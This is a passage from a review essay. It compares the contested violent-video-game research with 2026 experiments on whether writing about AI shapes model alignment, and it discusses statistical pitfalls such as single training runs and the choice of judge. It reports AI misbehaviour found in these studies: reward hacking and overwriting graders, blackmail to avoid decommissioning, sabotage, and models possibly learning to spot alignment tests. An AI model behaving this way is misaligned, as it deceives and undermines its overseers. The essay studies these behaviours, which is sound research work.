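The sample was also a problem. The scholars belonged to the APA's media division and to the mass communication division of the International Communication Association. Olson and Kutner objected that few of the psychologists did research, and that only a minority of the communication scholars were likely to know the evidence on media and youth violence. Anderson and colleagues agreed that many respondents weren't experts, but they thought real experts would show more agreement, because every major expert panel had reached the same conclusion.

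But those panels overlapped. Their example was a 2003 report whose lead author was Anderson himself. If journals were reluctant to publish null results, selecting experts by their publications on media violence would also favour people who had found effects. The very high agreement among paediatricians wasn't independent evidence either, since Anderson and colleagues thought it might reflect the AAP's success in telling its members what the experts had found.

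### Manufactured doubt and moral panic

In the same comment, Anderson and colleagues accused the media industries and their "apologists" of spending time and money to spread doubt, as tobacco companies had done. The comment drew parallels with other industries but didn't identify any sceptical researcher whom a media company had paid.

There is some evidence that the media industry supported sceptics. In a legal brief, the National Association of Broadcasters cited work by Ferguson and the psychologist Jonathan Freedman, including a paper Freedman wrote for the Media Institute, a think tank backed by media companies. Freedman disclosed that the Motion Picture Association of America had helped fund the review behind his 2002 book. But Markey and Ferguson say neither of them has ever received money or other incentives from a media company. One funded reviewer is also weak evidence about sceptics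 in general.

Companies can also influence research by controlling access to data. In 2020, Oxford researchers used play records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo to study players' well-being, and disclosed the arrangement. Their study wasn't about aggression, but companies that control such records can decide which questions researchers can study with them.

Players may resist the research without help from the industry. *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments* describes three studies of whether people who strongly identify as gamers post comments attacking research that threatens them.

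Markey and Ferguson accuse the other camp of joining a moral panic, in which fear of something greatly exceeds the threat it poses. They argue that politicians blamed games before there was evidence, and that researchers then supplied it. They report that the number of research articles on video games rose by nearly 300% after Columbine. Days after the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, before officials had said whether the killer played violent games, Senator Jay Rockefeller called for research to help Congress act on the issue.

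This sequence fits their account, but it would also fit a reasonable response to public concern. Their claim that the panic produced "junk science" needs separate evidence about the quality of the studies. Some sceptics have also relied on weak evidence. KQED's *Stop Blaming Video Games for Mass Killings* stresses the strong correlation between the growing popularity of violent games and falling youth violence, but almost any two steady trends correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

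### Effects on the research and its correction

It's much harder to show that advocacy changed studies' results than that it led people to exaggerate them. Researchers had the opportunity to favour one conclusion. Markey and Ferguson report at least 140 ways of scoring the noise-blast test, and describe work by Malte Elson in which scoring the same sample in different ways made violent games appear to increase aggression, reduce it or have no effect on it. Drummond and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that cited no contrary evidence. But psychologists have produced inflated results on subjects with no comparable political campaign, such as goal priming, so ordinary pressure to publish significant findings could explain much of the bias.

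Expectations could bias results in either direction. Markey and Ferguson suspect that participants often guess the purpose of an experiment and behave as the researchers want. Anderson and colleagues suggest that some sceptical researchers find no effect because they disguise the purpose poorly, so gamers guess it and deliberately behave unusually well. They cite a 2013 study in which gamers sabotaged research in this way.

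Official statements give the clearest evidence that correction was slow. Ferguson criticised the medical comparisons in 2009, but the AAP still claimed a broad consensus in 2016, according to Techdirt's *American Academy Of Pediatrics Claims Broad Consensus On Violent Media Effect* (2016). HuffPost criticised the AAP for again comparing media violence with passive smoking. In 2026, Cliff still found the comparison with cigarettes on the American Academy of Family Physicians' website.

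In the journals, seven years passed between the 2010 review, which played down publication bias, and the partial concession by Kepes, Bushman and Anderson. Advocacy may have contributed to this delay, since researchers who have publicly declared a question settled have more to lose by reopening it. Anderson and a co-author had written in 2005 that there was already a clear consensus on violent games. But the 2017 reanalysis by Hilgard and colleagues also depended on having the 2010 review's data, and one of its methods, p-curve, dates only from 2014.

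Strong beliefs can slow correction even when the evidence is available. In a 2014 experiment that Olson and Kutner describe, Tobias Greitemeyer gave 662 people summaries of two invented studies that reached opposing conclusions about violent games. Participants rated the study that matched their existing view more highly, and they were more convinced of that view after reading both. Media-violence researchers are still far from agreement. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* (June 2026), Lacko, Machackova and Smahel defended their longitudinal study against a reanalysis by Bushman and a co-author, whom they accused of reporting the results incompletely.

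## What have experiments on AI portrayals in training text found?

Researchers have run hundreds of studies of violent games but only about a dozen experiments on AI portrayals, nearly all from 2026. These experiments leave little doubt that text about AI can change how a model answers questions. Their results conflict on whether the change extends to situations unlike those in the text, and on how much of it remains after the rest of training.

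### Describing a behaviour without demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues generated about 150 million tokens of pro-hacking documents about Claude and 92 million tokens of anti-hacking ones. Words related to reward hacking were about equally common in both sets, so exposure to the topic alone shouldn't make models trained on them differ.

The team trained pretrained models of several sizes on either the pro-hacking or the anti-hacking documents. They then gave each model tasks that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. Another model judged whether the response cheated, for instance by playing down reported faults. In the largest model (XL), the cheating rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the pro-hacking documents and fell to 3.5% with the anti-hacking ones. In a separate Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%.

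Two models didn't fit the pattern. The pro-hacking documents didn't increase cheating in the model labelled L, which the researchers couldn't explain. The anti-hacking documents didn't reduce it in the model labelled S, perhaps because 10–15% of that model's answers were off-task anyway. Some of the criteria were also loose, since a description of a painting could count as a hack if its language was pretentious. More blatant cheating was much rarer. After minimal further training, the Haiku model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the code that graded its programs in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the untreated model.

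Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through several more realistic kinds of post-training. Every kind reduced the overwriting to zero or nearly zero, and all but one removed the increase in deception. In the exception, deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Small increases in milder reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance.

A side experiment suggests that later training can hide an effect without erasing it. The team took models that showed very little reward-seeking after training on example conversations, then rewarded them for cheating in a toy environment. All of them cheated more, but those trained earlier on the pro-hacking documents also became much more likely to reason about how to get reward.

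### Changing what a model reads from the start

Tice and colleagues controlled far more of their models' training data. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data in total. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

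The synthetic documents closely matched the test. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety, the team generated roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and takes the misaligned option, and roughly 2,800 in which it takes the aligned one. They generated none for another 1,503 questions, which they based on textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
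|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Negative documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive documents added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, which was almost as large on the held-out questions. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the work by Tice and colleagues guessed that much of the effect came from the test questions' similarity to the synthetic documents. The held-out results show that the models hadn't simply memorised answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about similar dangers, so even the held-out questions are fairly close to the training text.

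Adding negative documents is the most direct test of self-fulfilling misalignment, but it produced the weakest result, with no effect on the held-out questions. Ordinary text may already contain so much about dangerous AI that adding another 1% makes little difference.

The filtering result supports the hypothesis better, because filtering lowered the rate on both sets of questions. The filtered model wasn't just guessing, which would have given a rate of about 50%. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the result can't show that removing the negative writing lowered the rate. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had probably never seen in training the reasons an AI might have for deceiving people. It may have chosen the better option partly because it lacked reasons to choose the worse one.

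All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time on matched questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on the positive documents. The negative-text model ended up less misaligned than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But in some versions where they added the negative text only near the end of base training, the harm lasted through post-training.

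They also tested whether positive pretraining text protects a model against emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The positive text didn't protect against this, so a developer who accidentally rewards bad behaviour late in training can't count on it to prevent wider misbehaviour.

Positive text also varies in how well it works. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report from the Hyperstition project, describes training a model on 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, about angelic beings who are unfailingly helpful to humanity. Researchers then told the model that it was one of these beings. The report calls the results "mildly positive" but gives no figures. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories, and the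 report expresses growing pessimism about using fiction to give an AI its character.

### Moving the test away from the text

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt to scale up the work of Tice and colleagues, using their documents to train a model similar to the reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of the positive documents, another on the same amount of the negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason by solving problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated differences between the copies.

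On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The gaps largely disappeared on tests that looked less like the documents. Seven of these tests used chat, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations in which earlier models had tended to deceive. The positive and negative models scored about the same on five of the seven. Of the other two, the positive model did better on a blackmail scenario and the negative model on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests of the models as agents, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

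Training on either set of documents left the model at least as well aligned on every chat test as training on neither. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make misalignment more salient, which could help a model learn good behaviour in later training. This could also explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained on negative text did better than its baseline after post-training. But the models may instead have learned from the documents to recognise alignment tests and behave well on them.

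The two studies differed in the model, the amount of text and the later training, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it suggests that a large effect on questions resembling the documents is poor evidence that an assistant's everyday conduct will change. Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a player's hostile thoughts after a violent game to predict whether the player will hit someone.

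### Stories, principles and advice

Anthropic's researchers had more success with different training text and a test that did not resemble it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to fix a fault that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to decommission it and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

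The researchers generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, along with fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. They trained a base model on these and then on a general set of conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents that emphasised positive stories. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only a difficult conversation handled calmly. In another experiment, a model trained on documents about the constitution kept its advantage through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own responses.

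Training Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which Claude helps users think through their own moral dilemmas did even better on a related measure. Three million tokens of this advice reduced the model's average misalignment rate from 22% to about 1% across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Kutasov and colleagues needed about 85 million tokens to match that result with examples of Claude itself resisting temptations like those in the tests.

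The explanations seem to have mattered more than the good behaviour. When the researchers used around 30 million tokens of examples in which Claude just resisted the temptation to misbehave, the rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which Claude also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. The advice data was much less effective without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, with a rate of 19%.

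The advice results show that training text can greatly reduce this kind of misbehaviour without portraying AI characters in stories. But the figures don't show that advice is several times as effective as stories, because the 65% is for blackmail alone, the 22% is an average over three tests, and the models had different training histories.

### Why a working remedy doesn't identify the cause

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have encouraged it by accident, it might have been a side effect of training in other skills, or safety training might not have covered unfamiliar situations like this one, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third explanation largely accounts for the blackmail, and that Claude most likely learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

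There is good evidence of a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts through tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse on a test involving sabotage of cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training had applied mainly to a character called Claude.

The success of the positive stories is much weaker evidence that science fiction caused the behavior. Training on new text can outweigh a tendency wherever it came from, whether films about killer robots, a badly chosen reward or something else. The advice data worked at least as well, but that doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because it had read too little ethical advice.

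The researchers also argue that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning, which would be surprising if that stage had caused the problem. But this experiment used only tasks designed to make the model harmless. It doesn't rule out that misalignment arose as a side effect of the much larger collection of tasks that teach coding and other skills.

Even if the model did fall back on pretraining, the relevant text might not have been about AI. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treats the test as the start of a dramatic story. Human characters in thrillers often use secrets against their enemies, and the test seems to set up the same plot when the emails reveal an affair just before a deadline. A model could have learned that plot from stories with no AI in them.

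To identify the cause, researchers would need to pretrain two models on data that differed only in whether it included stories about dangerous AI, give them the same post-training, and then run the blackmail test. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on filtered data comes closest, but the filter also removed harmless writing about AI, and the model was too small for tests that require it to act as an agent.

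### Does post-training matter more than reading?

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. Some readers complained that such scenarios could help cause the misalignment they describe. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining influences a model's values much less than post-training does.

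The AI Futures Project's main evidence is how chatbots behave. Claude was trained on a vast amount of fiction about murderous machines, yet it mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be. When it goes wrong, for example by flattering users, the cause is more often something its developers accidentally rewarded. The project also expects post-training to take up a growing share of computing power and guesses that post-training's influence on a model's values will grow too, though it admits it has no formal argument for this. It notes that Hu and colleagues made their documents far more prominent than scattered stories would be in a huge pretraining collection, and that even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

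It also argues on practical grounds that one more scenario adds very little to what has been written about AI, and that if such text proved harmful, developers could filter it out far more easily than they could persuade everyone to stop discussing the danger.

The best reply to the essay came from a reader who accepted its practical arguments but thought it too dismissive of the possibility that a model in a situation unlike anything in its post-training falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. Good behaviour in everyday situations is weak evidence against this, because post-training covers those situations. The gap that Kutasov and colleagues found in Claude 4's training supports the reader's view, as does the side experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which an effect that had seemed suppressed reappeared under new rewards.

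The strongest recent evidence for the power of post-training comes from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and trained models on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules. They then showed each model 8,192 example assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. In later tests where the two conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

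In the same study, Baines and colleagues also tested whether the documents affected behaviour that later examples didn't cover. They taught models five of the charter's seven rules by example and left the other two to the documents. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller still when the documents described the two rules but contained no worked examples of clerks following them. So the documents influenced behaviour that later examples hadn't covered, but not reliably.

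Later training on an unrelated subject can remove an effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 documents in which helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content, though the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage was gone after 5,000 further training examples unrelated to animals. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) tried to instil good traits in Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that training on conversations was effective and that its effects carried over to unfamiliar situations.

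Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short comments into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on what it has just read, in light of a constitution. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and others only at the end. All then had the same post-training. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, only the models trained on the comments from the start made fewer risky choices than models trained without them. Their advantage over the models given the comments only at the end grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in one with three billion parameters.

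Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that late text worked almost as well as early text. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% when positive documents had appeared throughout base training and 15.2% when they had appeared only in the last 1%. The tests differed, which may explain the different results. Late text might be enough to change answers to questions that resemble it, while broader values might take longer to form. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when post-training used answers in a different voice from the comments, so the effect of early text still depended on later training.

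The claim that post-training dominates therefore seems right for situations that post-training covers and doubtful for the rest. Developers can't cover every situation, and the unusual, high-stakes ones that worry safety researchers are among the hardest to cover.

### When text about misbehaving AI is meant to help

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to use text about AIs doing harm to protect a model, which should fail if negative portrayals simply teach models to misbehave. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave in a special mode with an invented name and behave well otherwise. They then trained the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice while telling it that it was in this mode.

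When the prompt didn't include the name, the model trained on documents about a mix of bad behaviours gave misaligned answers 17% of the time on tests unrelated to the bad advice, compared with 41% for a model with the same later training but none of the documents. The model seems to have learned from the documents to treat its bad training as a special case. But O'Brien and colleagues couldn't reliably reproduce this protection in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that merely resembled the special mode brought back some of the misbehaviour. Training on the documents also worked no better overall than instructing a model to give harmful advice during the bad training and leaving out the instruction afterwards.

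*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a related attempt, which trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. The documents didn't stop the model from becoming misaligned more broadly when it learned to reward hack. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why only one attempt worked, but the first shows that the effect of a negative portrayal can depend on how the text explains the misbehaviour.

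### Portrayals of the people who use AI

The way training text describes AI's users may also matter. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) generated sets of about 12,000 documents each on how people use chatbots. The sets covered the same tasks and settings but gave users different motives. Most users wanted to help others in one set and to exploit them in another.

Copies of Qwen3-32B trained on text about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. They also behaved differently from the other copies in a trust game, where a player can send money to a partner, who receives three times the amount and may return some. When shown that the partner had exploited others ten times, they sent a person an average of $0.08 out of $10, but sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return.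 In a simulation of a shared resource, adding one of these copies to a group of four other models led all 15 groups to exhaust the resource. When the added model had been trained on text about helpful users, 14 of the 15 groups sustained it.

When Kumar and colleagues instead used documents about misaligned AI from Tice and colleagues, they found a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour. The distrust therefore wasn't just a general reaction to gloomy text about AI. Most of the main findings also held in a second model, though some details of the trust game results didn't.

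These experiments share a weakness with *Shallow Beliefs* and the main comparison by Brazilek and Tidmarsh. The researchers trained models that had already been through post-training, which is much cheaper than repeating post-training but can do unrelated damage. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured this damage in a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on synthetic documents about various hidden habits. The model's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, and its preferences became much less consistent. When Nutter and colleagues instead trained the pretrained version and transferred the changes to the finished model, the estimate was 25%.

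Kumar and colleagues compared copies of a model trained on two matched sets of documents, which should cancel out much of this damage because it affects both copies. Comparisons with the original model are less reliable. In the trust game, even the copies trained on documents about exploitative users sent more money to strangers than the original model did, which is hard to explain by how the documents portrayed people.

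### Direction, size and distance

The effects generally get smaller as the tests become less similar to the training text. Kutasov and colleagues and Minder and colleagues found the main exceptions, both using positive text that taught principles along with good conduct. None of the experiments found that negative portrayals of AI made a model substantially worse on tests very different from the training text after realistic post-training. Self-fulfilling misalignment would be a practical worry only if this happened.

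| Study | Text | Effect | Distance of test from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Claude reward hacks, or never does | Cheating 4.7% to 9.1%, or to 3.5%; mostly gone after post-training | Medium: same behaviour, new tasks |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs behave badly, or well | Misaligned choices 45% to 51%, or to 9% | Very close: matched questions |
| Tice and colleagues | AIs behave badly, or well | No change from 40%, or a fall to 6% | Close: similar new questions |
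| OpenAI | Documents from Tice and colleagues | Small gaps in the expected direction | Close: the same questions |
| OpenAI | Documents from Tice and colleagues | No consistent gap between positive and negative | Far: chat and agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and admirable AIs | Blackmail 65% to 19% | Far: agent test |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | AIs feel compassion for animals | 77% against 40%; advantage gone after 5,000 unrelated examples | Medium: new animal-welfare questions |
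| Minder and colleagues | An assistant's reflections on its values | Fewer risky choices, but only with early exposure | Far: unrelated dilemmas |
| Baines and colleagues | AI clerks follow a charter | Compliance with undemonstrated rules 19% to 53% | Close: same task |
| O'Brien and colleagues | AIs misbehave only in a special mode | Broad misalignment 17% against 41% | Medium to far: varied alignment tests |
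| *Shallow Beliefs* | Reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour | No protection against broad misalignment | Far: effects of later bad training |
| Kumar and colleagues | Users exploit others, or help them | Bad intent seen in 78% of harmless requests, against at most 2% | Medium: new requests from users |

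## How could selective reporting inflate the effect of AI portrayals?

Nobody has shown that publication bias distorts the research on AI portrayals. AI researchers have no list of training runs comparable to the ethics-committee records that researchers used to expose publication bias in medicine. The documented weaknesses are narrower, in that researchers make many choices that change the misalignment rate, they usually train each model only once, and some of them test their models on questions closely related to the training text.

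There is also some evidence against selective reporting. OpenAI described its results as negative, *Shallow Beliefs* states in its full title that its method failed, and Tice and colleagues reported that positive text did not protect against emergent misalignment. So researchers do report some disappointing results, but nobody can tell from these how many others go unreported.

### The choices open to an experimenter

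An experimenter has to settle at least eight things before there is a misalignment rate to report:

- The documents. Tice and colleagues compared their scenario-based documents with two collections of stories about admirable characters. The stories worked much less well, and their results are in an appendix.
- The dose. Baines and colleagues varied it from 1 million to 1 billion tokens.
- The training stage at which the model reads the documents.
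- The checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model that researchers test. In one of the models that Tice and colleagues trained on negative documents, the misalignment rate fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of negative text hadn't changed. They couldn't explain the fall.
- The wording of the prompt. For the model trained on ordinary text, the standard error across eight versions was about 2 points, so single versions typically differed from the average by nearly 6 points.
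- The system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model what it is. After post-training, the same model's rate ranged from 34% to 41% across four variants.
- The test. On OpenAI's agent tests, the model trained on positive documents behaved best when it could collude with other agents or falsify logs, and worst when it had to verify long documents.
- The judge, usually another language model, that decides which answers count as misaligned.

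The choice of judge (the model that scores the answers) and of cut-off can greatly change a measured misalignment rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers from models prone to emergent misalignment in different ways. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and low scores counted as misaligned. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the misalignment rate was 27% when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42% when a score of exactly 30 also counted, because the judge had given about 15% of the answers a 30. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge raised another model's rate from 3.7% to 8.0%. A researcher who chooses the judge or the cut-off after seeing the scores can therefore change the result using the same answers.

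Researchers also choose which models to feature. Baines and colleagues left a four-billion-parameter model out of their main comparisons because the documents had no effect on it at any dose they tried. They disclosed this in a footnote and gave the results in an appendix. If they hadn't, readers could not have known that the method failed on the smallest model.

The stage at which negative documents were added to training had the largest documented influence. Tice and colleagues added them throughout training, only during midtraining, or only in the last 1% of base training. The figures below that were measured after post-training are for models with no system prompt describing them as an AI.

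| When the model read the negative documents | Before post-training, matched questions | Before post-training, held-out questions | After post-training, matched questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Last 1% only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Three stages for adding the documents, four system prompts and two sets of questions give 24 possible estimates of the effect after post-training. All eight estimates for documents added throughout training show less misalignment than the baseline, by as much as 21 points, while all 16 for documents added late show more, by as much as 11 points. A team could therefore have claimed either that negative portrayals do lasting harm or that they do lasting good by reporting only some of these estimates.

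Tice and colleagues published all 24. Their main comparison uses the rise from 45% to 51% and the fall from 45% to 9%. If they had been picking results for their size, they would have used the 74% that late documents produced and the rate below 1% that late positive documents produced.

### Fifteen tests and no effect

Suppose that the added text has no effect at all, and that a team runs 15 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of giving a p-value below .05. The chance that all 15 are nonsignificant is .95 multiplied by itself 15 times, or about .46. The chance of at least one significant result is

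1 − .95¹⁵ = .54

Fifteen is a realistic number. OpenAI used two sets of questions, seven chat tests and several agent tests.

The chance would be 32% if only harm from negative text counted as a finding, but researchers in this field can explain a result in either direction. If negative documents make a model behave worse, that supports self-fulfilling misalignment. If they make it behave better, researchers can suggest that the documents made misbehaviour more salient and so easier to train away. The second explanation may well be right, but because either result would count as a finding, the relevant figure is closer to 54%.

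Real tests overlap, which lowers the chance of a false positive. If all 15 measured exactly the same thing, the chance would be back to 5%. But when tests overlap, a model that happens to come out of training slightly more cautious will do better on many of them at once, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### One trained model is one observation

A researcher could have one child play a violent game and another play a puzzle game, then ask each child thousands of questions about what they would do in a fight. The answers would measure the difference between these two children very precisely, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether the game caused it, because any two children differ.

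An AI experiment with one model per condition has the same structure. Asking more questions gives a more precise rate for each model, but the comparison still includes only two independently trained models. The unit of analysis should be the training run, because the researchers assigned each run to one kind of text or the other.

The rise from 45% to 51% that Tice and colleagues reported looks convincing at about 2.7 standard errors, but their error bars reflect only variation in the wording of the prompt, not in the training seed. They said they lacked the resources to train each model several times, and estimated that one model cost about $35,000.

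Suppose that runs differing only in seed have misalignment rates with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, and a 95% margin of

1.96 × 4 × √2 = 11 points

The 6-point rise could then reflect anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 17, so it would be uninformative. The 36-point fall with positive documents would be between 25 and 47 points, which is clearly a real change. The late negative documents raised the rate by 22 and 29 points before post-training, both well outside the margin. So the evidence that negative documents can change a base model's answers doesn't depend on the 6-point rise.

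More questions would hardly help, because with 2,671 questions the sampling error of a rate near 45% is already only about 1 point. If the runs vary by 4 points, a significance test that allows only for that 1 point will show a difference between two models trained on the same text about 63% of the time. Four runs per condition would cut the margin to 5.5 points, at a cost of roughly $280,000 for the eight models.

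Choosing which run to report adds to the error. If a team trains five models, each on a different kind of document, and none of the documents has an effect, the highest of the five rates will on average be 4.7 points above the true rate. A team that reported only that model would appear to have found an effect nearly as large as the rise from 45% to 51%.

The baseline matters too, because every comparison uses it. If the model trained on ordinary text scored 4 points too high by chance, every reported fall would be 4 points too large and every reported rise 4 points too small. Tice and colleagues found that this model favoured whichever answer came first more than their other models did. A model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%, because the researchers averaged scores over both answer orders. This habit therefore pulls the baseline towards 50% and might explain part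 of the gap between the baseline and the model trained on filtered text.

### How much do runs really vary?

The 4-point figure is an assumption, and studies of other tests suggest that it could be too high or about right. Averages over many tests are very stable. The 2025 paper *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes three reruns of the last tenth of training for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The average over ten tests stayed within 0.2 points, while the score on one test moved by 1.7 points. Those runs shared the first nine-tenths of their training, so they probably understate the variation between complete runs.

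Small effects on single tests are less dependable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results from three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model. The baseline's average score varied by only 0.5 points, but the treatment's effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A team that ran only one seed could have reported a small harm or a small benefit, depending on the seed.

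Fine-tuning a finished model can be even noisier. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the three most variable of the highlighted language tests had standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points across five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variation researchers usually quote. It treats the spread between runs of the same recipe as the result of "doing nothing at all", and any claimed effect has to stand out from that spread.

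A model's score can vary even without retraining, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs of nine models on small mathematics tests. One of the tests has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds about 3 points. Averaging repeated tests reduces this noise, but not the differences between training runs.

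Tice and colleagues defended their single runs partly by citing work on the stability of training. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Training mostly followed a consistent course, though some runs were outliers. This is mildly reassuring, but the largest of those models had 410 million parameters, and the models in the portrayal experiment had about 17 times as many. Even if training is stable, answers to questions about deceiving a developer could still vary from run to run.

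None of these measurements covers misalignment rates after pretraining on different portrayals. If the standard deviation of those rates across runs were 1 point, the margin between two single runs would be under 3 points, and the 6-point rise would be credible. Readers can't tell whether the standard deviation is that small until someone repeats the runs.

### Tests from the same sources, and titles that even things out

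An effect can look larger than it is even when researchers report everything. Tice and colleagues wrote documents to match their questions and included the AI's reasons for rejecting the other option. They explained that they used highly targeted text to elicit the effect as strongly as possible. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but a poor way to estimate how much ordinary writing about AI changes ordinary behaviour.

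The researchers tested the questions on GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Models that had developed emergent misalignment also scored worse. So the questions clearly distinguish good answers from bad ones. But a model can learn which answer an AI gives in such a dilemma without becoming any less likely to deceive someone while carrying out a task.

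Results on less closely related tests were weaker. The positive documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on a personality questionnaire, but hardly changed the five broad traits psychologists use to describe normal personality. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits. A reader who saw only the fall from 45% to 9% would expect a much broader change.

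Wording can also make an effect look larger. The full title of the study by Tice and colleagues, which says that writing about AI "Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment", gives equal weight to a 36-point fall and a 6-point rise that disappeared on the held-out questions. Tice and colleagues call the rise notable in the abstract but modest in a heading in the body. The late-training results fit the title better, because the documents had large effects in both directions, but the abstract doesn't quote those results.

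The highest figure from a set of experiments has a similar problem. Even when all results are published, an "up to" percentage usually comes from the setting where chance and the true effect both raised the result. Readers need the results from the other settings to judge how typical it is.

### Can synthetic documents stand in for natural text?

Self-fulfilling misalignment is a worry about human-written text, but most of the experiments use synthetic documents. If models respond more strongly to synthetic text, these experiments will overstate the effect of human-written text.

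Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, provide the most direct comparison. They identified patterns of activity inside four models that, when strengthened, made the models misbehave. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated those patterns most, and many were about villains, domination and manipulation.

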